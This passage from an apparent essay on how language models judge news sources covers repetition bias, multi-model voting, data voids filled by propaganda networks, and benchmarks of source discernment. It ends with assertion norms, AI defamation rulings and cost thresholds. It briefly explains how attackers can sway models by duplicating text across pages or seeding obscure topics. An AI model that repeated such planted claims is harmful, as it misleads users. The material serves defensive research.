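| One table that names two accounts | 6.2 points |

The models were clearly wrong in the second row, because an account that posts the same thing twice provides no more evidence than if it had posted it once. Yet the repetition made every model favour that account over the government. The first and third rows each have two accounts that agree, so the evidence is the same, but the shift was more than five times as large when the text appeared twice. The models responded mainly to the amount of repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

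People make a similar mistake, called the illusory truth effect, when a statement seems more accurate to them because they have encountered it before. Anyone can exploit this weakness in a model by publishing the same text on several pages.

An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and also instructed it to consider credibility. When a government table competed with an unsourced table, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

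All 13 models are small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026, and they had to choose an answer without writing out their reasoning. A stronger model that can list its sources before answering may well do better. The researchers also point out that software could delete the duplicate in their experiment. That is harder on the web, where copies have new headlines and reworded sentences, and where deleting a page without checking where its information came from could remove an independent source.

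### Agreement among models that read the same posts

A developer might try to catch such errors by asking several models and taking a vote. Hu, He and colleagues found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (November 2026) that voting offers limited protection. They tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six events discussed on Twitter, including the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. Each model acted as an analyst reading a feed of posts. Each post was truthful, but the selection and order of the posts suggested a conclusion that none of them established.

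Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. In one feed about the siege, the number 13 appeared among reports of hostages, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Early posts about an attack in Paris placed a police officer at the scene and later ones reported his death, so the model inferred that he had been the first victim. A model that accepted a rumour in these tests went beyond its evidence, but its conclusion may still have been true.

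Five runs of the same model then voted on each rumour, or another model reviewed their reports along with the original posts. Acceptance stayed above 50% under both procedures. In the Paris example, all five runs and the reviewer agreed. They had all read the same misleading feed, so their agreement was further evidence about how models read that feed but almost none about the attack.

Even if the runs had made their errors independently, a vote would not have helped, because voting improves accuracy only when the voters are right more often than wrong. If five voters each have a 70% chance of wrongly accepting a claim, a majority accepts it 84% of the time. Hu and colleagues had more success with a monitor that checked whether any single post directly supported the claim. Passing on its assessment raised accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points in the four models they tried. They also warn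 that downstream systems should not treat repeated agreement as independent evidence.

### When one publisher fills the search results

A search could find a denial of the Cargolux story, but many false claims concern subjects so obscure that no reliable outlet has written about them. Researchers call such a gap a data void, and a propagandist can fill one easily.

Desmarais (2025), in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, reports for Euronews on an August 2025 NewsGuard audit of chatbots. One question was whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The claim came from a fabricated report that imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and included AI-generated audio in Grosu's voice. Mistral, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, Meta's chatbot and Inflection's Pi repeated the claim as fact, and several linked to sources in the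 Pravda network, a Russian influence operation that runs false news sites.

The audit tested only ten false claims, and some of the prompts tried to get around the chatbots' safeguards, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users see such answers. It does show that a citation is little help when it leads to the propagandist, because a user who followed the link would have found a page that supported the answer.

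Finding a second outlet does little to confirm a report from a network of this kind, because the network can supply the other outlets itself. Ten sites under one operator count as one source, and that source is nearly worthless if the operator publishes whatever serves its purposes. The lack of a denial elsewhere is also weak evidence for the claim, since Romanian and Moldovan journalists may not have noticed it or may have chosen not to publicize it.

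The lack of any report of the remark itself is more informative. The leader of parliament insulting the whole country would be major news in Moldova, so if established outlets there haven't reported it after several days, that is evidence against the claim.

### Grouping pages by their origin

A model with several search results can count origins in roughly this way:

1. **Look for credits.** Phrases such as "according to the *Courier*" or an agency's name under the headline often identify the origin directly. The model should open that page and repeat the step until it reaches a writer who claims to have seen the event, read the document or spoken to the source.
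2. **Look for signs of uncredited copying.** Identical quotations prove little, since two reporters may have attended one press conference. Shared mistakes are much better evidence. Two sites that misspell Varga's name in the same way almost certainly have a common source.
3. **Compare times and details.** A page published after the *Courier*'s, with no fact that the *Courier* lacked, is probably a copy.
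4. **Treat each group as one report, with the strength of its origin.** A page of unknown origin should not count as a new source just because it fails to credit anyone.
5. **Search for the origin's latest word.** A correction, retraction or explanation there affects the whole group.

By this method, the five pages about Varga count as one report, so the probability that she has resigned is still 67%, the same as with the *Courier*'s story alone. A model that treated all five as independent, each with the *Courier*'s likelihood ratio of 8, would multiply the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 8 five times and get odds of more than 8,000 to 1.

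Now suppose a news agency reports that a senior ministry official told its own reporter about the resignation. This official may be one of the two who spoke to the *Courier*, so the report may not have a separate origin. If it were certainly independent and equally strong, it would have a ratio of 8 and raise the probability to 94%. If there is a 20% chance that the official is one of those two, and in that case would have told the agency the same story whether or not it was true, the ratio is only about 2.2 and the probability rises to 81%. A signed statement from the ministry would be stronger evidence than any number of further reports from unnamed officials, because the model could read it without relying on them.

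## Weighing a source's reliability against a surprising claim

Ana Varga had been in trouble all week, so one report in the *Courier* was enough to make her resignation more likely than not. Much important news is far less expected. Suppose the prime minister of the same country has a secure majority, and the odds that he will dissolve parliament this morning are 1 to 1,000. If a source reports that he has done so, a model has to weigh how reliable the source is against how unlikely the event was.

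### Hume's maxim and the lottery

In *Of Miracles*, Hume proposed a rule for the extreme case, that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event. When someone claims to have seen a dead man come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that this happened or that the speaker is lying or mistaken.

Richard Price, a minister who prepared Thomas Bayes's work on probability for publication, attacked this argument in *Four Dissertations* (1767). He pointed out that people often rightly believe reports of very improbable events. Any particular lottery result is extremely unlikely beforehand, yet an ordinary newspaper report of it leaves little doubt. Price also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. A reader who rejected all nine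 reports would treat a paper that is right six times in nine as if it were never right. Price concluded that an event's improbability does not in itself make testimony about it less reliable.

Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, explains what goes wrong with Hume's rule in the lottery case. A lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time. The one-in-a-hundred chance of a mistake is much higher than the one-in-a-million chance that a given ticket wins, so under Hume's rule, the holder of the printed number should not believe the newspaper.

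But a mistaken paper could have printed any of 999,999 wrong numbers. If they are all equally likely, the holder's number can appear in the paper in two ways:

- The ticket wins and the paper is correct: 1/1,000,000 × 0.99 = 0.99 in a million.
- Another ticket wins and the paper prints this number by mistake: 999,999/1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1/999,999 = 0.01 in a million.

The odds are 99 to 1 that the ticket won, so the holder should believe the paper.

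Hume's rule works much better when there is only one way to be wrong. Millican's example is a yes-or-no test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. Suppose the test is right 99.9% of the time. Among a billion people, it would correctly identify 999 of the 1,000 who have the condition and wrongly identify about a million who don't. A positive result would be correct only about one time in a thousand. Price's principle fails here because it would make the result 99.9% certain.

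Under Millican's revised rule, a report can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that particular event would be even less probable than the event. The genetic test doesn't meet this condition, but the newspaper does, because it would almost never print that exact number by mistake.

A model also needs to estimate the event's own probability carefully. Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and thinks the prince reasoned soundly. As Millican notes, this reasoning could prevent anyone from learning about surprising new phenomena from others. The prince had known only a hot climate, so his experience was a poor guide to what happens in a cold one. A model whose training text ends before an event is in a similar position, and should be wary of giving a claim a tiny prior just because nothing like it appears in that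 text.

### A news agency and an anonymous account

Suppose a news agency would have reported the dissolution of parliament by now with probability 0.9 if it had happened, and with probability 0.0001 if it had not. For an anonymous social media account, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. The likelihood ratios are 9,000 and 50, so the posterior odds are:

Agency: 1/1,000 × 9,000 = 9, or 9 to 1

Anonymous account: 1/1,000 × 50 = 1/20, or 1 to 20

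The agency's report raises the probability from 0.1% to 90%, and the account's post raises it to about 5%. The table shows these results as counts over 1,001,000 imaginary mornings.

| | Agency | Anonymous account |
|---|---|---|
| True reports, on 1,000 mornings with a dissolution | 900 | 500 |
| False reports, on 1,000,000 mornings without one | 100 | 10,000 |
| Odds that a report is true | 9 to 1 | 1 to 20 |

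Most of the difference comes from the false-report rates. The agency is less than twice as likely as the account to report a real dissolution, but it is a hundred times less likely to report one that did not happen. If the agency's false-report rate were 0.001 instead of 0.0001, its report would leave the odds of a dissolution slightly below even.

The anonymous post still makes the event about 50 times more probable than before, which is a good reason to search. A second account of the same quality would raise the odds to 2.5 to 1 if it were independent. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Price's basic objection was that Hume underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses. But anonymous posts about the same rumour are rarely independent.

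### What determines the false-report rate

The false-report rate depends on the claim as well as the source. Motive can affect it, as with Laplace's example of a lottery witness who has an interest in one number. Suppose the newspaper's clerk owns the ticket in the example above and prints its number whenever the paper gets the result wrong. The probability of a false report of that number is now one in a hundred. The odds that the ticket won fall from 99:1 to about 1:10,000, although the paper makes no more mistakes than before.

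Hume described a more common motive in the second half of the essay. People enjoy feeling surprise and wonder and causing them in others, so false reports of exciting events are especially common. A social media account that earns money from views has more reason to invent the fall of a government than a change in fishing quotas.

A source's reliability also depends on its access to the event. In an example from Goldman's article on experts, a driver rests in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The driver seems entitled to believe the descriptions until they look up and see that the speaker is blindfolded. Similarly, a news agency's correspondent in parliament can see whether the session has ended, but someone posting from another continent probably cannot, however honest they are.

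A source's track record can provide direct evidence of how often it publishes false reports, but showing that the rate is very low takes a very long record. Suppose a source has had *n* chances to publish a false report of a certain kind and has never done so. If its true rate were 3/*n*, it would have a clean record only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably lower than 3/*n*. For a month-old account with one chance a day, that limit is 10%. To support a rate of 0.0001 from its own record alone, an agency with one chance a day would need 30,000 clean days, or about 82 years. A model can reach a conclusion sooner by pooling similar outlets and events, but its estimate then depends on how similar they really are.

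An outlet's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy on surprising stories. A newspaper may be right 99% of the time mainly because most of its stories are about football results and scheduled votes.

Sources take more care when an error would hurt them more. An agency that wrongly reported a dissolution could lose customers, and its reporter could lose their job, whereas the owner of an anonymous account can delete it and open another. But checking takes time, so a careful agency may publish an hour later.

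### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Two sources often disagree, for example when one paper reports that the prime minister has dissolved parliament and another that he has only threatened to. Goldman asks how a layperson who knows too little to judge the dispute directly can still choose between two experts. The comparison is with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. For experts, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

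| Evidence | What a model can do with it |
|---|---|
| The arguments on each side, and how well each expert answers the other | Compare the documents and witnesses behind two reports, while allowing for the fact that a poor argument can be fluently written |
| Agreement from other experts | Look for reports with separate origins |
| Other experts' assessments of the two, including credentials | Look up regulators' rulings, retractions and published ratings |
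| Interests and biases | Look up owners, funders and political ties, though some will be secret |
| Past track records | Compare earlier reports with what later turned out to be true |

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends almost the same questions to policy makers as a way to decide who to believe when they cannot judge what to believe.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence, because a prediction that only an expert could make may later be checkable by anyone. A layperson who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. A model can apply this test unusually well to news, since it can search years of an outlet's old stories and the facts of most public events eventually become clear, but the model still depends on other people's records of what happened.

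A critic could reply that the tests themselves require expertise. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether laypeople can reliably use such methods to reach a better justified judgement when experts disagree. This worry is serious for disputes in economics or medicine, where experts may disagree for decades about who was right, but less so for whether a parliament was in session on a certain Tuesday.

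A model has to avoid grading outlets by how well they agree with what it learned in training, which may be outdated. If it did this, it would give its lowest marks to the first outlets to report the capture of Maduro. Goldman's layperson cannot make this mistake because they have no opinions of their own on the disputed subject.

### Learn2Discern: how much models respond to reliability

These tests are useful only if a source's reliability affects how far a model changes its answer. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called Learn2Discern to measure this. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. They then told it that a named news site had given a figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a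 half, one, two or three.

The 4,248 questions came from trivia collections, tests of numerical common sense, real search queries, World Bank statistics and a long-running survey of American opinion. The 132 news sites covered three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability, with 22 sites in each combination. The researchers ran nearly 670,000 trials across 13 models.

They then calculated the rank correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change in the model's answer. The correlation would be 1 if more reliable sites always produced bigger changes, and 0 if there were no relation. Overall, it was 0.03. The correlation with popularity was 0.07, also small but about twice as large. For a stricter comparison, the researchers paired trials with the same question and multiplier but different sites. In every model, the more reliable site produced the larger change in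 51% or 52% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

Newer and larger models were better in other respects. When a source contradicted a correct first answer, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But their correlations with source reliability were almost the same, at 0.032 and 0.026. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model judge whether a figure is plausible, but judging a source requires knowledge of that source.

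Lack of knowledge explains only part of the problem. When the researchers asked models to rate the sites, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had some information about reliability but made little use of it. In one prompt, the researchers told models to rate the site before answering and to change their answers more for reliable sites. This raised the correlation between the published scores and the size of the change to 0.089, while the correlation with the models' own ratings was 0.46. Because the prompt combined a rating with an instruction, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. The prompt is easy to add to a search system, but even with it, the published scores had only a slight effect.

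The models might have ignored the sites because they discounted the user's account of what the sites had published. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with two small models. In one version, the prompt stated that the model had searched the web and verified that the site gave this figure. In another, the claim appeared as a retrieved snippet. The correlations stayed between 0.002 and 0.037.

The experiment has several limits as a test of news reading:

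- Every answer was a number, and many concerned old statistics. A news site's general reliability is weak evidence about Angolan schools in 1984.
- Reliable and unreliable sites gave equally inaccurate figures, because the researchers chose the multiplier separately from the site. A model that ignored the source therefore lost no accuracy in the experiment, although it would lose some on the real web.
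- The models kept their first answers in about 48% of trials. Pairs in which neither site changed the answer count as ties, which pulls the paired result towards 50%.
- Most of the models were old by late 2026. The newest, GPT-5, dates from 2025.

These limits make the exact figures hard to apply to breaking news, but they don't explain why the models made so little use of their own ratings.

### The SMeL Test: ranking sources and using them

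A second benchmark showed the same gap between models' knowledge of sources and their behavior. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. The documents imitated sources from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* down to the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and rambling texts with no author. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry lists a disability institute's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a short story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

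In the first task, models received a question, 15 irrelevant web pages, and one untrustworthy document that contained the only answer. The prompt told them to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had no better source. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy figure almost every time.

The second task added a trustworthy document that gave a different figure, and the models did much better. They did less well with real articles from Reuters and from unreliable news sites, perhaps because both kinds were written in a similar style. In the third task, models had to summarise a subject without using facts from the unreliable source. Models that reason in writing before they answer did better on all three tasks, but larger models in the same family often did no better than smaller ones. All the models could identify the more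 reliable sources when asked directly.

A model seems to use its knowledge of sources mainly when a better source contradicts a bad one. The experiment by Schuster and colleagues, in which models preferred government agencies to social media accounts, also gave models two conflicting sources. This matters for breaking news because the first report of a surprising event is often the only one, and a model is most likely to repeat a bad source when it has no other source to compare it with.

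Some of the failures in the first task may be less serious than they look. A model that answered "a short story gives the figure as $9.5 billion" would have told the user enough to discount the figure, but the instruction to abstain did not allow that answer.

### Track records, labels and curated evidence

Learn2Discern required models to remember how reliable each news site was. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) put the track record in the prompt instead. In an invented village, Oren and Teo forecast the river's level each week. In a 20-week log, one had been right 18 times and the other 10. Six models then judged new claims that one or the other had endorsed.

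All six models used the forecasters' past records when judging new river forecasts. They gave the better forecaster's prediction 15.5 to 41.1 percentage points more credence than the worse forecaster's. If both river levels are equally likely beforehand and past accuracy continues, a forecaster who is right 90% of the time deserves 40 points more credence than one who is right half the time. Two models came close to 40 points, and the others mostly gave the record too little weight.

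Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster 18.2 to 30.3 points more about hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a summer fever. They gave the same person almost no extra credit for claims about spirits. Trust can reasonably weaken as the subject changes, but these models seem to have extended it rather far, because success in forecasting a river is little evidence of knowledge about disease. The experiment used only eight pairs of claims, so the exact figures are uncertain.

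Models also react to a source's label when they have no track record to judge it by. Guan reports that Khan and colleagues (2026) found systematic preferences among named sources, and that these preferences changed considerably with the framing of the question. In another of Guan's own experiments, models rated meaningless statements attributed to a physicist or a spiritual leader. They mostly favoured the spiritual leader when the statement used New Age vocabulary, and the physicist when it used terms such as "entropy". A forger could exploit this by writing in the style that readers expect from the source.

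Developers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the evidence themselves. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on the six-point scale of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six labels equal weight. Without outside documents, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning helped little, and web search helped moderately, although PolitiFact's own articles were available online.

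The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database, and scores rose by 233% on average. The best score was 0.90, up from 0.27, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. However, each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that received the right summary only had to copy the answer. The experiment shows that models can follow a good source selected for them, but it is much weaker evidence that they can judge sources themselves. Also, no fact-checker will have written about an event from ten minutes ago.

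### Whether reliability ratings are political

A developer could supply a model with ratings of news sites instead of finished fact-checks, but people still have to produce those ratings. Professional journalists produce NewsGuard's scores, for example, and some American conservatives accuse the company of marking down right-wing outlets for their politics. If the accusation is true, a model that used the scores would give every user answers affected by the raters' politics while appearing to judge only accuracy.

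In DeVerna and colleagues' tests, nearly 99% of the sources cited by models with web search met NewsGuard's standard for general credibility, according to Stanford, but the mix leaned left, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact. They counted a site as left-leaning if Democrats on Twitter had shared links to it more than Republicans had, which does not establish that the site's reports were slanted. The lean could come from the models, the search engines, the ratings or real differences between outlets, and the study does not establish which.

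Ashkinaze and colleagues avoided depending on one company's ratings by using a score from Lin and colleagues (2023), which combines what several sets of ratings have in common. They report that the sets broadly agreed about the same sites, so the quirks of a single rater are unlikely to explain the scores. This agreement is weaker evidence against political bias, because raters with similar backgrounds could share a bias, just as several outlets can share one mistaken source.

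A better test would be to take left-wing and right-wing outlets with the same score and count how many of their reports of events later proved false. If the right-wing outlets consistently had fewer false reports, the ratings would be unfair to them. The test would work best on simple factual questions, such as whether a vote passed, because the two sides can usually agree on the answer.

Even an unbiased rating gives a whole site one score, although the site may be excellent on medicines and poor on films. A rating is a reasonable starting point when a model knows nothing else about an outlet, but evidence of the outlet's reliability on the particular subject should replace it. Ratings should also have little influence on how a model treats opinions, because a score for factual accuracy doesn't show whose opinion is right.

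### Small and local witnesses

Caution about unfamiliar sources can be unfair to honest people. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man who is wronged when an all-white jury refuses to believe his truthful evidence and so reaches a false conclusion.

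A model can make a similar error without any hostility towards the speaker. Suppose a village radio station reports that a nearby dam has burst. The prior odds of a burst are 1 to 1,000, and the station had a 50% chance of reporting a real one by now. If its false-report rate is 0.001, the report raises the odds to 1 to 2, or about 33%. A model with no information about the station might assume a rate of 0.01, as it would for an anonymous account. That would give odds of 1 to 20, or about 5%, and the model might not mention the report to someone who lives below the dam.

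Learn2Discern gives some reason to expect such errors. The models responded more to a site's popularity than to its reliability, which favours a famous but careless outlet over a small and accurate one. They were also 93% more accurate about countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, than about other countries. Across the datasets, models made better use of outside information where their own first answers were more accurate. If the same holds for news, people in poorly documented places face two disadvantages, because models know less about those places and learn less from correct reports about them.

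A model should distinguish a source with no record from one with a bad record. Several retracted stories are evidence that a source often makes false reports, whereas a short record or an unfamiliar name mostly leaves its error rate uncertain. Poor grammar and the use of a regional language are not evidence of inaccuracy. But a model shouldn't believe everyone who claims to be a local witness, since a deceiver can make the same claim.

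Local sources often have better access to an event. A station five kilometres from the dam is better placed to know what happened than a national newspaper in the capital, and the newspaper's silence in the first hour is weak evidence against the station's report. A model can look for details that would be hard to invent, such as the name of a flooded street, and compare them with river gauge readings or the water authority's notices. It can also check how accurate the station's reports of earlier floods were, which is more relevant to this claim than the station's fame or national ranking.

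## Choosing whether to assert, relay or withhold

Once a model has judged its sources, it has an estimate of how likely a report is to be true. For Ana Varga's resignation, the estimate was 67% after the *Courier*'s story, and 81% after a news agency's report that might have come from the same official. Whether 81% is enough for the model to write "Ana Varga resigned this morning" depends on what an assertion requires of a speaker and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

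### What a speaker needs before asserting something

The strictest well-known rule, from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), is that you should assert something only if you know it. Williamson's evidence is mostly about how people react to assertions. A listener can answer almost any assertion with "How do you know?", which would be a strange question if the speaker did not need to know. It also sounds wrong to say "Varga has resigned, but I don't know whether she has", although both halves could be true.

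In another of Williamson's examples, a friend tells the holder of one lottery ticket in a million, "Your ticket didn't win," after the draw but before anyone has seen the result. The friend is almost certainly right, but has no information about the draw and doesn't seem entitled to say so. If that is correct, a high probability is not enough for an assertion. Similarly, if 2% of ministers leave office each month, a model could answer "The minister did not resign today" without searching and be right more than 99.9% of the time. But it would be wrong whenever the minister had resigned, which is when the question matters. A model therefore needs evidence about the particular event as well as a high probability.

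Critics find the knowledge rule too strict. Suppose a hacker posts a fake signed resignation statement on the ministry's website. A model that asserts the resignation on that basis behaves reasonably but still breaks the rule, because nobody can know something false. Williamson replies that such a speaker breaks the rule but has a good excuse.

Jennifer Lackey's rule, from *Norms of Assertion* (2007), has two conditions. It must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and the speaker must assert it at least partly for that reason. The model that trusted the ministry's website meets both. Lackey developed the rule for speakers like Stella, the creationist teacher who teaches evolution without believing it. Because the rule doesn't require belief, it fits a language model better than rules that do. The second condition is harder for a model to meet. A model that writes "Varga has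 resigned" only because training rewarded confident answers would break the rule even if its evidence was good.

In practice, the two rules require much the same behavior. A model cannot tell which of its well-supported claims are the rare false ones, so it would make the same checks to try to follow either rule. Both rules forbid asserting the resignation at 67%.

### Whether a language model can testify

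Some philosophers doubt that these rules can apply to a model. Richard Moran and others defend the assurance view, on which telling someone something means taking responsibility for its truth. A person who is wrong can apologise, or lose a friend's trust or a job, whereas a model has no job and may not remember the conversation.

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think a model trained for correctness may meet the first requirement but not the second. Users can click a thumbs-down button, but that is closer to reporting a faulty product than to holding a speaker to account. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller prefer an intermediate category, quasi-assertion, for machine output that people treat much like an assertion and judge by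 similar standards.

Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which a system produces on behalf of a person or company. When a station loudspeaker announces that a train is late, the railway company is making the assertion, not the loudspeaker. This seems the best description of a commercial chatbot, because it identifies someone who can answer for mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the railway approved its recording, but no one at OpenAI or Google approved a particular sentence about Varga.

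The choice of theory matters less to the user, who may cancel a trip because of the answer whether or not it counts as a real assertion. The rules can therefore serve as standards for the output, with the developer responsible for meeting them.

### Why relaying a claim is not neutral

A model that writes "The *Courier* reports that Varga resigned" asserts only that the paper published the story. But as the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out, listeners usually assume that a speaker mentions something because it is relevant. In an old example, a ship's mate who dislikes the captain writes in the log, "The captain was sober today." The entry is true, but readers will conclude that the captain is usually drunk.

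A relayed rumour can mislead in the same way. If a user asks for a short biography of Varga and the model adds that an anonymous post accuses her of taking bribes, the user will reasonably assume the accusation deserves attention. Calling the post anonymous doesn't fully remove that impression. Daniel Wegner and colleagues found a related effect in *Incrimination through Innuendo* (1981). People thought worse of a political candidate after reading a headline that only asked whether the candidate had links to wrongdoing. Even a headline denying the link lowered their opinion somewhat.

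A model can also mislead by choosing which reports to relay. If it relays weak rumours about one party's ministers but withholds equally weak ones about another's, its answers would together favour the second party, even if each were accurate.

A model should require better evidence before volunteering a claim than before discussing one the user has mentioned. A user who asks about a rumour has usually heard it already, whereas the user who wanted a biography had probably never heard of the bribery accusation. Newsrooms require attribution for disputable facts, but a model that attributes a claim must still decide whether it is worth repeating.

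### When the law treats a repeated claim as the speaker's own

Under long-standing English and American law, a person who relays a defamatory claim is generally liable as if they had made it, even if they name the source correctly. A newspaper that prints "The *Courier* reports that Varga took bribes" may have to prove that she took bribes, not just that the *Courier* reported it. Without this rule, anyone could safely spread a lie by attributing it to somebody else.

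There are several exceptions, which vary between countries:

- **Fair reports.** The law usually protects an accurate account of what someone said in court or parliament, even if the statement was false.
- **Neutral reportage.** English law and some American courts protect a neutral report of an accusation when the news is that someone made it, as when one party leader accuses another.
- **Distributors.** A bookseller is usually liable only after learning, or having reason to know, that a book is defamatory.
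- **Online services.** Section 230, an American law of 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there.

The last exception probably does not cover text that a model composes. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, concludes that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

The Munich regional court went further and treated a model's output as Google's own statement. Its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026), concerned two AI Overviews that Google had shown in January. Someone had searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Both overviews began with "Yes", described subscription traps and connected the publisher with unrelated companies. One linked source, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

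The court gave three main reasons for holding Google directly responsible, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The overviews used their own words, and they contained claims that appeared in no source. The publisher would also have had no other legal remedy, because it could not sue the linked websites for something they had never published.

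Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The judges replied that people who make a statement are not normally excused because others could disprove it with further research, and that the overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Google has said that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), but this is a weak defence of claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.

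One part of the case came closer to ordinary relaying. Google cited customer reviews to support the complaints that the publisher ignored letters and was hard to reach by phone. The court found that reviews by unknown people did not establish that the complaints were true, and that Google had adopted the complaints by writing its own version. An answer that began "Several anonymous reviewers complain that" might have done better, because the judges also noted that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable. But it might still not have been safe, since the order forbids Google to spread the claims in the form shown as well as to assert them.

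The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight, because an algorithm produced the text and it did not express anyone's conviction. Google was therefore answerable as a speaker even though nobody at the company held the opinion. This is close to the idea of a proxy assertion. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome this as necessary accountability. The decision is an interim injunction from a regional court, and Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS International. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, compares it with a second German decision that took a different approach.

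American courts have not settled the question. On 19 May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of financial misconduct in a lawsuit, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. The answer went to a journalist who knew ChatGPT's limitations and had seen repeated warnings. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that the court therefore thought a reasonable reader in that position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". In effect, the warnings stopped the output from counting as an assertion. Tedone questions whether courts will keep giving warnings this weight as people come to trust AI more.

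In another case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge declined to apply the same reasoning at an early stage (Adams, 2026). On 24 July, the judge refused to dismiss an American activist's claim over 22 outputs, including false accusations of rape. Google relied on its disclaimers, but the court had no evidence of which disclaimers users had seen. Starbuck had also written to Google's legal department before the first of the 22 outputs, which might help prove that Google knew of the problem. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not find Google liable.

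In his complaint, Starbuck cited a figure from Google's chatbot for the number of people who had received falsehoods about him, 2,843,917. Google objected that he could not accuse the system of constant fabrication and then rely on it for this number. Adams allowed the figure because it was possibly true, which is all that Delaware requires at this stage. The figure is very weak evidence, because a chatbot that makes up court convictions could just as easily make up a user count.

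These cases mostly concern claims that the systems made up or assembled wrongly. They leave open how courts would treat a model that accurately relayed a newspaper's false accusation and named the newspaper.

### Deriving thresholds from costs

A model can combine its estimate of how likely a report is to be true with the harm of each mistake. Suppose asserting a falsehood does 9 units of harm, relaying a falsehood does 2, and withholding a truth does 1. Relaying a truth does 0.3, because the user gets a less definite answer than they could have had. Asserting a truth and withholding a falsehood do no harm. Only the ratios between these numbers affect the choice.

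If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the average costs are:

assert: 9 × (1 − p)

relay: 2 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p

withhold: p

The model should choose the response with the lowest average cost. Withholding and relaying cost the same when

p = 2 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p, or p = 2 / 2.7 ≈ 74%

Relaying and asserting cost the same when

9 × (1 − p) = 2 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p, or p = 7 / 7.3 ≈ 96%

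So the model should withhold a report if the probability that it is true is below about 74%, relay it between 74% and 96%, and assert it above 96%. The table shows how these thresholds apply to Varga's resignation, assuming that a signed statement from the ministry would raise the probability to 99%.

| Evidence | Probability | Assert | Relay | Withhold | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
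| The *Courier*'s story | 67% | 3.00 | 0.87 | 0.67 | Withhold |
| An agency report that may share its source | 81% | 1.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 | Relay |
| An agency report that is certainly independent | 94% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.94 | Relay |
| A signed ministry statement | 99% | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.99 | Assert |

The first row may seem too cautious for a user who has asked about the resignation. The penalty of 2 assumes that relaying a false report does real harm, for example by introducing the user to it. If the user has already read the *Courier*'s story, the penalty for repeating it and noting its weak sourcing might be only 0.5. The lower threshold would then fall to 0.5 / 1.2, or about 42%, and the model should relay the story at 67%.

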